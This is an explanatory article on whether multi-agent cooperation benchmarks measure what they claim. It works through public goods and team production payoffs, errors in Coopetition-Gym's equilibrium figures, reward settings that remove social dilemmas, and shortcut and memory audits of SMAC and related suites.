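# How to judge whether a multi-agent cooperation benchmark is diagnostic: reference environments, human experiments and transfer between games

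## What does it mean for a cooperation benchmark to be diagnostic?

A cooperation benchmark is a set of games or simulated tasks that researchers use to measure how well several AI agents work together. Some of the games come from experimental economics, where people have played them for money for decades. Others are small simulated worlds. *SocialJax* (2025), for example, describes a suite that covers public goods and shared resources that agents can use up. Results usually appear in a table that ranks agents by average score.

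Such a table shows that one agent scored higher than another on these games. Readers generally also want to know whether an agent can build trust or return a favour, or whether it would share work sensibly with other agents inside a company. A benchmark is diagnostic when its scores support a conclusion of this kind about a named ability or mechanism, beyond ranking the agents.

### Agents, environments and policies

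An environment is a simulated game or task with fixed rules. At each step, every agent observes part of the situation and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state that depends on all their actions, and each agent receives a reward. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) uses the usual formal version, a "partially observable Markov game", where the reward function maps the state and all the agents' actions to one number per agent.

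An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards over one run. Researchers often discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, ten points received two steps from now count as 8.1.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each agent starts with an untrained policy, plays the environment many times and shifts its policy towards actions that raised its return. The simplest method is independent learning, in which each agent uses only its own experience and reward. The other agents are learning too, so the conditions each one faces keep changing. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) describes how agents in games with an incentive to be selfish often end up in greedy play and mutual defection unless the designer modifies the rewards.

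Language-model agents, by contrast, are built on systems that learn to predict the next word of a text (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). To run a game, a program describes the rules and the history in words, prompts the model for a move and reads the move from the reply. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, ran four models this way and required each reply to contain step-by-step reasoning followed by an action in a fixed format.

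A score should be read differently for a reinforcement learner, whose behaviour reflects the reward its designer chose, than for a language model, whose behaviour reflects the wording of the prompt and whatever its training text contained about such games, including textbook answers. Madmoun and Lahlou classed 83% of their agents' reasoning as generic or as role-play when the agents received only neutral advice before a game.

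### A public goods game with numbers

*Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* (Pfattheicher and Keller, 2014) uses a common version of the public goods game. Four players receive 20 tokens each. Without consulting the others, each player decides how many to keep and how many to put into a shared pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four players, regardless of who contributed. Other papers, such as *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* and *Conducting interactive experiments online*, use the same numbers.

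Each player's payoff is therefore 20, minus their own contribution, plus 0.4 times the sum of all four contributions.

| What the players do | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each player who keeps everything | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three contribute 20, one contributes nothing | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |

In the middle row, the pool's 60 tokens become 96, and each player gets 24. The free-rider also keeps the 20 tokens it did not contribute.

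The factor 0.4 is the marginal per-capita return, the amount a contributor personally gets back for each token in the pool. A token is worth 1 if the player keeps it, so contributing it loses the player 0.6 whatever the others do. When no one contributes, no player can gain by contributing, so universal non-contribution is the Nash equilibrium. For the group, however, each token in the pool yields 1.6, so full contribution gives the highest total and is the social optimum.

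A game in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate, is a social dilemma. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* gives the general condition for a public goods game of this type: the marginal per-capita return must be below 1, while that return times the number of players must be above 1. (Equilibrium is a poor forecast of people. Pfattheicher and Keller's subjects, who could also punish one another, contributed about 65% of their tokens.)

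Whether a game poses a social dilemma depends on its payoffs, and a small change to them can remove the dilemma even though the game keeps its name. Madmoun and Lahlou also ran a four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 4.0. The marginal per-capita return is then 1, so a player who contributes a token gets a full token back. Contributions reached 100% when the agents could exchange one-word messages, but this is not evidence that they overcame a dilemma, because they had nothing to gain by free-riding.

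### Dilemmas and coordination tasks

In a pure coordination task, the agents' interests coincide and the only difficulty is matching their actions, as when two agents must lift a box at the same moment. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) include in this category the well-known benchmarks StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (a battle game), Hanabi (a card game) and Overcooked (a kitchen game), because in each game the best outcome for the team is also the best outcome for every member.

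The Stag Hunt is close to a pure coordination problem. Hunters do best when they all go after the stag, and none of them gains by leaving while the rest stay, but each risks being the only one who turns up. Madmoun and Lahlou had groups of four different language models play it. No agent cooperated without communication, but cooperation rose to 96.7% when each could first send a single word. The word left the payoffs unchanged but affected what each agent could expect of the others, which is enough to make cooperation worthwhile in a Stag Hunt.

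In a ten-round public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6 and an option to punish, the same messaging device raised contributions from 48% to 71% of tokens, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the fall to the exploitation and punishment of agents that had signalled willingness to cooperate. A benchmark would therefore record an improvement if it scored contributions but a decline if it scored payoffs. Success in the Stag Hunt would not have predicted this result, because a Stag Hunt offers no reward for exploiting a cooperative partner.

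### Ranking agents and diagnosing them

The experiments in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) rank language models by how much they cooperate, but don't establish why they differ. The models played a public goods game in which they could join an institution that sanctions free-riders. At a multiplier of 1.2, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.73 of 20 tokens, and OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 3.95. Llama's policy might give weight to the other players' payoffs, respond to the threat of sanctions, or simply reproduce the generous answer that its training text associates with such questions. All three would produce an average near 18.73, so the average can't distinguish between them.

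Changing the game helps to separate them. With a higher multiplier, an agent loses less by contributing, so one that weighed this loss against the benefits should contribute more. At a multiplier of 2.5, Llama contributed 18.80, which reveals little because its contribution was already near the maximum. o1-mini's contribution dropped to 1.43, which is hard to reconcile with that kind of weighing.

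*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) connects this problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", a made-up predicate that applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to things examined later if they are blue. Both descriptions fit the observations, but they imply different colors for emeralds examined after that date. Similarly, "cooperates" and "gives the generous-sounding answer" may both fit every scored round of a benchmark but imply different behavior in the next game. More rounds of the same kind will not distinguish between them, but deliberately varying the rounds can.

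Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. The idea goes back to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in a 1955 paper, quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), that the question arises whenever a test serves as a measure of something that nobody can measure directly. A trust score therefore needs evidence that it measures trust. *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it and a metric that scores the task. For a cooperation benchmark, the phenomenon might be reciprocity, the task a repeated two-player game and the metric average return. The benchmark then measures reciprocity only if the game requires it and the return reflects it. Consistent scores are not enough to show this. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory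 of Capability* (2025) separates validity from reliability, the property of giving the same measurement on repetition.

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts performance on something else that matters. Bean and colleagues treat it as one component of construct validity, but a test can predict well and still measure the wrong thing. Kearns found that common statistical methods for extracting abilities from language-model scores often recover little more than model size. If larger models do better at both a trust game and office work, scores on the game will predict performance at the work even if the game has nothing to do with trust.

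Evidence on these points is often missing. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78.2% defined what they measured, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 53.4% figure is generous because the reviewers also counted authors' own arguments that their design captured what users want. The review did not cover reinforcement-learning suites.

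### Coopetition-Gym v1

Coopetition-Gym v1, which Pant and Yu of the University of Toronto released in May 2026, is a useful running example because its documentation states what each part should test. "Coopetition" is a management research term for relationships in which firms cooperate to enlarge a market and compete over their shares of it.

Coopetition-Gym has twenty environments in four tiers of five. The first tier concerns interdependence, where fixed weights set how much each agent's outcome depends on the others'. The second concerns trust and reputation, with a trust level that falls three times as fast after defection as it rises after cooperation. The third covers collective action and loyalty, and includes a public goods game. The fourth covers reciprocity, where agents respond to their partners' recent moves. The *Environment Reference* names a challenge for each environment,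 such as "free-rider dynamics" or "long-horizon impulse control". In every environment, an agent's action is a single number, the amount it puts into cooperation. Two to six agents play for 40 to 200 steps.

Pant and Yu trained sixteen learning algorithms on the suite. Seven are independent learners, and the other nine pool information across agents during training, although each agent acts alone afterwards. The suite also has reference policies from game theory and four environments whose parameters Pant and Yu fitted to business histories, including the Samsung-Sony joint venture in LCD screens.

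Its most distinctive feature is the separation of payoff from reward. The payoff is what the rules of the game give an agent; the reward is the signal on which the algorithm trains. Users can choose among three settings:

- private, in which an agent's reward is its own payoff
- integrated, which adds a weighted share of each partner's payoff (in the Samsung-Sony case Sony puts a weight of 0.86 on Samsung's payoff, and Samsung 0.64 on Sony's) and, outside the interdependence tier, a term for trust, loyalty or reciprocity
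- cooperative, in which every agent receives the average payoff of the group.

The four-player public goods game shows how much this choice of reward matters. Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth is deciding. Under private reward, free-riding raises the fourth player's reward from 32 to 44. Under cooperative reward, free-riding lowers it to 29, so the learner has no reason to free-ride. Under integrated reward, the effect depends on the weights. Contributing a token lowers the player's own payoff by 0.6 and raises the other three players' combined payoff by 1.2, so it increases the player's reward if the weight on their payoffs exceeds 0.5. The rules and payoffs are the same in all three settings, but only some of these learners face a dilemma. Pant and Yu therefore recommend training under all three, and warn that a ranking from only one may be an artefact of the reward.

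### What users infer from a score

People who cite a cooperation benchmark usually rely on one or more of five inferences.

| Inference | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From score to mechanism | An agent with a high return in a trust game has learned to build trust | A simple rule that ignores the partner earns as much |
| From one environment to its tier | A result in one trust environment will hold in the other four | The environments share a label but reward different behaviour |
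| From game to human behaviour | Agents contribute as much as people do, so the game captures human cooperation | The averages agree for unrelated reasons |
| From one game to another | An agent that returns favours to one partner will do so among six | The policy relies on details of the game it learned in |
| From game to real work | Agents that sustain a common pool will divide a software project well | Real work has unclear goals and payoffs that nobody has written down |

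When a result is reported with an explanation, readers can easily miss that the explanation is an inference. Pant and Yu report that independent learners match or beat the algorithms with pooled training in the trust and reciprocity tiers, and they suggest that pooled training destabilises reciprocal play. The returns establish the ranking, but the explanation needs separate evidence, such as a record of how the trained agents respond when a partner defects. It also requires an environment that poses the right problem, and designers cannot assume that theirs does. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes a game that looked like a dilemma but gave the highest total payoff when one player defected.

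Reynolds's central claim is that good evidence for each of two neighbouring inferences does not necessarily support the two together. Reynolds asks whether any two studies concern the same system, cases, conditions, outcome and period. In the paper's legal example, a model answers 90% of benchmark questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in a product's drafts. Both figures can be true while a fifth of the finished memos omit a controlling case, because neither study measured omissions.

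Even studies that match on every point can fail to combine. Let B be an agent's score on a cooperation suite, D its behaviour in an unfamiliar game, and Z the outcome when it works in a real team. In the notation of Reynolds, the forecast from score to work is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B),

where the sum runs over the possible behaviours d in the unfamiliar game. One study might estimate how behaviour there depends on the score, and another how work depends on that behaviour. The formula asks for something further: how work depends on behaviour among agents with a given score. The two studies suffice if the score carries no extra information about work once the behaviour is known. That could easily be false. Some agents may score highly because their developers trained them on similar games, and these may behave well in any game while doing no better than others at work.

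A company can avoid the whole chain by testing agents on a sample of its own tasks, which Reynolds calls replacement. This is often a better basis for decisions about those tasks, but if the company tests only one system, it cannot tell from the result whether benchmark scores predict performance on them.

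## Does the environment pose the cooperation problem it claims to pose?

A game can test whether an agent resists free-riding only if free-riding would earn the agent a higher payoff than cooperating. Researchers can check this before they train any agents. When the payoffs follow a formula, the check takes a few lines of algebra. In a simulated world without a formula, researchers have to estimate the payoffs by running agents with known behaviour.

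### Checking a game that has a formula

The check has three steps:

1. Find the equilibrium by holding the other agents' contributions fixed and asking whether one agent gains by contributing a little more or less.
2. Find the social optimum by asking the same question about the group's total payoff.
3. Start from the optimum, let one agent defect, and see whether its own payoff rises.

The group's gain from cooperation is the difference between payoffs at the equilibrium and at the optimum. The temptation to defect is measured by how much a player gains by defecting while the others cooperate. In the four-player public goods game described earlier, both gains are large: full cooperation raises each player's payoff from 20 to 32, and a lone defector's payoff rises from 32 to 44.

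Limits on actions can also remove the dilemma. If the calculated equilibrium contribution exceeds the maximum the rules allow, selfish agents will contribute that maximum.

### Coopetition-Gym's team production game

TeamProduction-v0 is the free-riding baseline of Coopetition-Gym's collective-action tier. Pant and Yu treat it as a test of whether an algorithm can find any cooperative equilibrium in a team of this kind. Four agents each choose an effort between 0 and 50. Their joint output is

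Q = 25 × (total effort)^0.7.

Each agent receives a quarter of the output and loses 1 for each unit of its own effort. Because the exponent is below 1, each further unit of effort adds less output than the one before.

One more unit of effort raises output by 17.5 / (total effort)^0.3. The agent that supplies it receives a quarter of this, 4.375 / (total effort)^0.3, and gains as long as that amount exceeds the cost of 1. This holds until total effort reaches 4.375^(1/0.3), or about 137, which is 34.2 per agent if they split it equally. The group receives the whole increase in output, which exceeds the cost until total effort reaches about 13,900. The four agents can supply at most 200 in total, so the group does best when everyone works at the maximum.

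Pant and Yu use the same formula and constants but put the equilibrium at 3.53 per agent.

| Effort of each agent | Payoff of each agent |
|---|---|
| 3.53 (equilibrium according to Pant and Yu) | 36 |
| 34.2 (equilibrium according to the formula) | 161 |
| 50 (maximum) | 205 |

The figure of 3.53 cannot be right. If all four agents work at that level and one switches to 50, that agent's payoff rises from 36 to 61, even though it bears the whole cost of the extra effort.

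Some of the trouble comes from two errors in the paper behind this tier, *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Yu and Pant, 2026), though neither explains the figure of 3.53. Yu and Pant set up the correct condition for total effort but omit the number of agents from the last line, so their formula for effort per agent gives the total, 137. A similar error makes their formula for the social optimum algebraically identical to the one for the equilibrium, although they state that the optimum is higher.

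More seriously, Yu and Pant's worked example contains no free-riding problem. It describes a software team of six with a productivity factor of 30 and a maximum effort of 10 each. Yu and Pant put the selfish equilibrium at 0.62 per member, about 6% of capacity, but the formula gives a total of about 65, or 10.9 each. That is above the maximum, so every member does best by contributing the maximum effort.

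The documentation page for Coopetition-Gym's *TeamProduction-v0* repeats the formula and constants but reports yet another set of results: an equilibrium effort of 6.8, an optimal effort of 18.4 and a price of anarchy of about 2.5. The price of anarchy is the group's payoff at the optimum divided by its payoff at the equilibrium. The formula gives a ratio of 1.27, and the page's own effort levels give 1.9.

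These discrepancies change what the environment can measure. By the formula, full cooperation gives each agent a 27% higher payoff than selfish play. With 3.53 as the equilibrium, it would appear to give more than five times the selfish payoff. The error also makes agents look more cooperative than they are. Pant and Yu describe "above-Nash" cooperation as the mark of success in this tier and use a Nash policy as the lower bound for scores. A purely selfish learner that settles at 34 would seem to contribute almost ten times the Nash level. The environment's free-rider count would not reveal the problem, since it flags only agents whose effort is below 15, or 30% of the maximum. The environment reports its equilibrium value while it runs, so users can check which number the code applies before they interpret a score.

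The formula also has more than one equilibrium, because it fixes only the total supplied. If three agents supply 45.7 each and the fourth supplies nothing, the fourth earns 196 and the others 150, and no agent gains by changing its own amount. Part of the problem is therefore who does the work, unlike in a public goods game, where contributing nothing is best whatever the others do. An agent could earn a high individual return here by holding out until the others fill the gap.

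In an appendix, Pant and Yu describe TeamProduction-v0 with a different production function. Output there depends on the geometric mean of the four efforts (the fourth root of their product), and the agents earn a bonus when total effort passes half of the maximum. One idle agent reduces output to zero, so no agent can free-ride by doing nothing. The bonus adds a coordination problem, because an agent's effort may be worth little unless enough others contribute. A result from one version of the game would be weak evidence about the other.

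### A trust game with little temptation

The same check gives a surprising result for Coopetition-Gym's *TrustDilemma-v0*, a two-player game meant to test whether agents can resist short-term gains from defection. Each agent has 100 units per round and keeps whatever it does not invest. It also earns a return on its own investment, which flattens out as the investment grows, and receives half of a joint surplus that is largest when both agents invest heavily.

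According to the documentation, the selfish equilibrium of a single round is an investment of about 35, and the optimum is 100. By the payoff formula, each agent earns about 158 at the equilibrium and 177 at the optimum. If both invest 100 and one then drops to 35, its own payoff falls to about 174. The best deviation, to roughly 80, gains it less than half a unit. These figures leave out any weight on the partner's payoff, which would further reduce the incentive to deviate.

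The single round thus looks much more like a Stag Hunt than a Prisoner's Dilemma: the danger lies in investing heavily while the partner does not. Over many rounds the trust mechanism adds a further penalty for defection, but there was hardly any temptation for it to counteract. Full cooperation in this game is weak evidence of patience. (The documentation puts the price of anarchy at 2.3 in one place and 1.55 in another, while the formula gives 1.12.)

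### Payoff curves for games without formulas

In a grid world, cooperating takes a long series of movements rather than a single action, and no formula links those movements to the final payoff. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore treated whole policies as if they were single moves. They trained some policies under conditions that encouraged cooperation and others under conditions that encouraged defection, paired them in every combination, and averaged the rewards to get an ordinary two-by-two payoff table for each version of the game.

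The game counts as a sequential social dilemma if the payoff table meets four conditions. Mutual cooperation must yield a higher payoff than mutual defection, than cooperating with a defector, and than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. Players must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed, when defecting against a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one, or fear, when defecting against a defector yields more than cooperating with one.

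In the game Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player. Leibo and colleagues, who designed the game, counted frequent use of the beam as defection. Most settings that met the conditions were Prisoner's Dilemmas, but some were not dilemmas. For example, when apples grew back very quickly, one player could not collect them all, so removing the rival brought no benefit. In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are nearby at the capture. Different settings of this game produced a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt and Chicken (in which greed is the only reason to defect).

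For games with more than two players, researchers usually draw a Schelling diagram. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) defines it as two curves, one showing what an agent earns by cooperating and the other what it earns by defecting, for each number of other cooperators. The table below gives the points on these curves for the public goods game and TeamProduction-v0 when each agent contributes either everything or nothing.

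| Other agents who cooperate | Public goods: contribute 20 | Public goods: keep 20 | Team production: effort 50 | Team production: effort 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 | 46.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 | 107.0 | 96.6 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 | 158.5 | 157.0 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 | 205.0 | 208.5 |

In the public goods game, defecting always yields 12 more than cooperating. In team production, cooperating yields more unless all three other players cooperate. Only then is there a conflict of interest, because defecting yields 3.5 more for the defector but reduces each other player's payoff by 46.5.

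The curves can also confirm that a game meant to reward joint action does so. *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) describes a six-player environment built as a repeated Stag Hunt, where players either paddle or flail. When three of the other five paddle, the sixth player earns about 800 by paddling and 490 by flailing, so it has an incentive to join them.

Plotting the curves of a Schelling diagram requires cooperating and defecting policies, and the methods for obtaining them differ. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) trained them in modified environments that forced the behaviour. In Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly in depleted areas, the modification stopped cooperators from picking apples in those areas. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone clears waste, it removed the defectors' ability to clean. *SocialJax*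 also uses Schelling diagrams to show the payoffs of its games.

More recent work can skip training. *OpenSocialJax* (October 2026) gave the language model GPT-6-Luna one of two roles. The cooperator's prompt described an agent that cares about the whole group, and the defector's prompt described one that cares only about its own score. The rest of the prompt and the payoffs were the same. Both environments met the conditions for a dilemma. This method needs few resources and is easy to repeat, but the curves depend on how well the model pursues the goal in its prompt. A defector that plays badly will make defection look less profitable than it is.

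Trained policies can mislead in the same way. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* covers three games from Melting Pot, a widely used suite, with 225 episodes for the policy combinations in each diagram. Commons Harvest and Clean Up, close relatives of Harvest and Cleanup, passed the test for a social dilemma. Externality Mushrooms failed, although its design seemed to set private gain against the common good. Red mushrooms reward only the player who eats them, while green ones share a larger reward among everyone. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish player does better by eating green ones, because it shares the reward when others eat the new ones.

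Agents trained directly on the full game did not discover this. They ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little, which an observer could easily have mistaken for the result of a dilemma. They did not learn to eat green ones until the researchers introduced the players gradually. Low cooperation among trained agents is therefore poor evidence that a game is a dilemma, because the agents may have failed to learn what was good for them.

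Payoff curves compare only the two kinds of behaviour that the researchers chose, so a third policy might do better than both. They also leave out how hard each behaviour is to learn. Leibo and colleagues found Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs in both Gathering and Wolfpack. Yet larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering, where the difficult skill is aiming at a rival, and less in Wolfpack, where it is hunting together.

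Averages can also hide differences between players. In games where agents have different roles, one may face a temptation that another does not. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) therefore requires that each agent separately prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. This matters for much of Coopetition-Gym, where partnerships are often unequal. Comparisons with people need a similar precaution. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) checked the human and simulated versions of its game separately because their parameters differed.

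### How the reward can remove the dilemma

All these checks concern payoffs, whereas a reinforcement learner responds to its reward. Adding a share of the partners' payoffs to the reward, as Coopetition-Gym's integrated setting does, removes the dilemma from the four-player public goods game once the weight on each partner exceeds 0.5, as noted earlier. If D is that weight, the condition is

0.4(1 + 3D) > 1.

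Beyond that point, a learner that contributes everything maximises its reward and gives up nothing. When the weights are unequal, an agent passes that point if its weights sum to more than 1.5, so some agents in a group may face a dilemma while others do not. Cooperative reward removes the dilemma for every agent.

The threshold depends on the game. The documentation for Coopetition-Gym's *PublicGoods-v0* specifies five agents and a multiplier of 2. The return per token is again 0.4, but with four partners the threshold falls to 0.375. Pant and Yu list the environment with four agents, which makes the threshold one third if the multiplier stays at 2.

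This weight also measures the size of a dilemma. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) considers games in which each player keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. It defines a game's self-interest level as the largest s at which cooperation becomes the best choice. With n players, a share s corresponds to a weight D = (1 − s) / ((n − 1)s). In the four-player public goods game, the level is 0.4, which corresponds to D = 0.5.

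| Game | Weight on each partner's payoff at which cooperation becomes the best choice |
|---|---|
| Public goods, four players, multiplier 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Clean Up, seven players | between 0.4 and 0.5 |
| Commons Harvest, seven players | between 0.33 and 0.4 |
| TeamProduction-v0, from its formula | 0.04 |

The figures for Clean Up and Commons Harvest are converted from estimates in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, which come from training agents while gradually reducing the share of reward they keep. TeamProduction-v0 differs greatly from the other environments because its agents should work at full effort even if they give each partner's payoff only a twentieth of the weight they give their own.

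The extra terms in the integrated reward need checking as well. In PublicGoods-v0, a loyal agent's reward includes 0.6 times its teammates' payoff and 0.2 for each token it contributes, both scaled by its loyalty, which runs from 0 to 1. Pant and Yu define the teammates' payoff as an average, but Yu and Pant define it as a total. With the average, a fully loyal agent still loses 0.16 on each token it contributes in a given round, so loyalty alone cannot make contributing worthwhile, although its designers intended it to. With the total, contributing becomes worthwhile once loyalty exceeds about 0.52.

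Pant and Yu have a good reply to the complaint that such rewards remove the dilemma. They deliberately vary the reward while keeping the payoffs fixed, so a change in behaviour can be traced to the reward, and a resulting change in the ranking of algorithms is itself a finding. They also argue that the weights describe real ties between organisations. If two firms share production, one firm's losses hurt the other, and a model that ignored this would misrepresent their situation.

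The second argument is sound for a model of a particular partnership, but it changes what can be concluded from cooperation. If the weights are part of the firms' true interests, the check for a dilemma has to include them. Agents that cooperate under those weights may be following their interests without having overcome any temptation to defect.

The case for varying the reward is stronger, provided that researchers report each setting and score all of them in payoffs. At D = 0.6, full contribution in the four-player game gives a reward of 89.6 but a payoff of 32, so comparing returns across settings would mostly compare the weights. When scored in payoffs, the settings serve as controls for one another. If an algorithm contributes fully under cooperative reward and nothing under private reward, it can evidently learn to play the game, and the private incentive stops it from contributing.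 If it contributes nothing under either, as could happen in a game like Externality Mushrooms, researchers should look for a learning problem before they call the agent selfish.

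## Can agents score well without the skill being tested?

A game can pose a real cooperation problem and still reward agents that lack the ability its designers meant to test. Researchers check for this by training an agent without that ability. For example, they remove the agent's memory if the benchmark should test memory, or hide the other agents from it if the benchmark should test how agents respond to one another. If this restricted agent scores as well as an unrestricted one, the game does not require the missing ability. A lower score is weaker evidence that the game does require it, because the restricted agent may have learned badly.

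### Winning battles without looking

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) became perhaps the most popular benchmark for cooperative reinforcement learning. On each of its 14 maps, a team of agents fights an army controlled by the game's built-in AI. Each agent controls one soldier and sees only its surroundings, so a high win rate looked like evidence that agents could coordinate with partial information.

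In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained teams in which each agent received only its own ID number and the time step. Such an agent can learn a script, such as advancing for ten steps and then firing, but it cannot react to what happens in the game. On at least four maps, these teams won about as often as teams that could observe the game. On several others they won less often but still did well, and they failed completely on only four maps.

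Scripts work on these maps because every battle starts with the same soldiers in the same places and unfolds with little randomness. If a game always starts and responds the same way, some fixed sequence of actions is optimal, so what the agents cannot see no longer matters.

The result also depended on the training algorithm. On one map, scripted teams learned nothing when trained with MAPPO but did well with QMIX. The failure of a single restricted agent is therefore poor evidence that a game has no shortcut.

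For SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues randomised the soldiers' types and starting positions, gave each type its true sight and attack range, and repeated the test. Scripted teams failed to learn a good policy on any map, including maps where MAPPO and QMIX won often. As a second check, the researchers tried to predict a trained team's own estimates of its future reward with and without information about the battle. Hiding everything but the time step raised the error, measured as a fraction of the average estimate, by at most 0.07 on the original maps and at least 0.12 on the new maps they tested.

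Randomness forces agents to look at the battlefield, but they must rely on one another only if one agent sees something that matters to a teammate's decision and that the teammate can neither see nor infer. Ellis and colleagues call this meaningful partial observability. They built a harder variant of SMACv2 in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to keep seeing it. Teams came close to solving some maps when every member could see the enemies in range, but struggled to reach modest win rates when only the first spotter could.

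### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, extended this kind of test to 37 scenarios. (A Dec-POMDP is a game in which teammates share a reward but each sees only part of the state.) The scenarios came from:

- the Multi-Particle Environments, in which simple agents move around a plane
- SMAX, a faster reimplementation of SMAC with maps in both the old and the new style
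- MaBrax, where each agent controls part of a robot's body
- the card game Hanabi
- the kitchen game Overcooked and a redesigned version of it.

The audit compared agents with memory, whose neural network carries information from one step to the next, with reactive agents, which respond only to what they currently observe. The researchers trained both kinds ten times per scenario, using different random seeds. They then paired runs that had the same seed, scenario and algorithm, and subtracted the reactive agents' return from the return of the agents with memory. Pairing keeps differences between seeds or algorithms from obscuring the effect of memory.

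They then applied a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones account for more of the total rank than expected by chance. Memory gave a significant advantage in 16 of the 37 scenarios, or 43%.

Returns show whether memory helps, but not how agents use what they know. For that, Tessera and colleagues used measures from information theory. One of them gives the relevance of an agent's history to its actions:

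history relevance = I(M; A | O) / H(A | O)

Here A is the agent's action, O its current observation and M its memory. H(A | O) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the observation is known, and I(M; A | O) is how much of that uncertainty the memory removes. Suppose the observation leaves two actions equally likely, so there is one bit of uncertainty. If the memory determines the action, history relevance is 1. If the memory makes one action 89% likely, about half a bit of uncertainty remains and history relevance is about 0.5.

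Three further measures concern pairs of agents:

- how much one agent's observations and history help to predict a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate itself has seen
- how closely two agents' simultaneous actions depend on each other, given what both observe
- how much one agent's past helps to predict a teammate's next action, given the teammate's own past.

Such estimates tend to be above zero even when there is no real connection. The researchers therefore shuffled each agent's actions within each run, recalculated the measures and counted only values above the shuffled average.

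| Suite | Scenarios | Memory raises returns | Teammate's information predicts actions | Simultaneous actions depend on each other | Teammate's past predicts actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Particle Environments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, old maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, new maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
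| Overcooked, redesigned | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

History was relevant to the agents' actions in all 37 scenarios but improved returns in fewer than half. In the others, the agents evidently carried information about the past that was of no use to them. A researcher who looked only inside the network would wrongly conclude that all of these games test memory.

The Multi-Particle Environments were the only suite in which every scenario met all four criteria. In Speaker-Listener, a stationary agent sees which landmark is the goal and must guide a moving partner through a narrow message channel. Memory added 14.8 points there, and the listener's actions depended strongly on the speaker's past. In Simple Spread, agents must cover different landmarks without exchanging messages, so each must account for where the others are heading. However, the suite has only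 three scenarios, and the criteria are lenient. A scenario passes each of the three pairwise measures if just one agent meets the criterion under one of the training set-ups.

A teammate's information helped predict actions on two of the three new SMAX maps, the same proportion as on the old maps. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the redesign may not have increased the agents' need for one another's information as intended. This result is tentative because there are only three new maps.

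An agent with memory can count steps and so follow a script, which a reactive agent without a clock cannot do. This could explain why memory helped on all nine old maps, even though scripts had been enough on many maps of the original SMAC. An advantage from memory therefore doesn't establish that agents remember anything about the enemy or their teammates.

Tessera and colleagues stress that their results describe the policies learned by two algorithms, MAPPO and its independent-learning counterpart IPPO. A stronger or weaker algorithm might give different results in the same scenario. This limit matters most for the 21 scenarios where memory brought no significant gain. A network with memory can always ignore it, so the best policy with memory is at least as good as the best without. Yet in 14 of the 21, the median difference favored the networks without memory, by as much as 220 points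 in one Overcooked kitchen. The networks with memory had trouble learning there, so the comparison doesn't show whether memory would have helped if they had been trained well. The researchers explain their Hanabi result similarly, as they found that the algorithms failed to make good use of memory.

### Conventions that replace observation

Agents that train together can settle on a convention that removes the need to observe one another. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game to show this. At each step, each of four agents sees its two neighbours' last actions, chooses an action and predicts the actions of all the others. The team's reward is the accuracy of the predictions.

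Agents with observations and memory scored 9.97, close to the maximum. Agents that saw nothing, not even their own past actions, scored about 9. Each of these blind agents had settled into a pattern of actions that its teammates could predict without watching. The agents that could see behaved in much the same way, and their observations were only weakly related to their actions.

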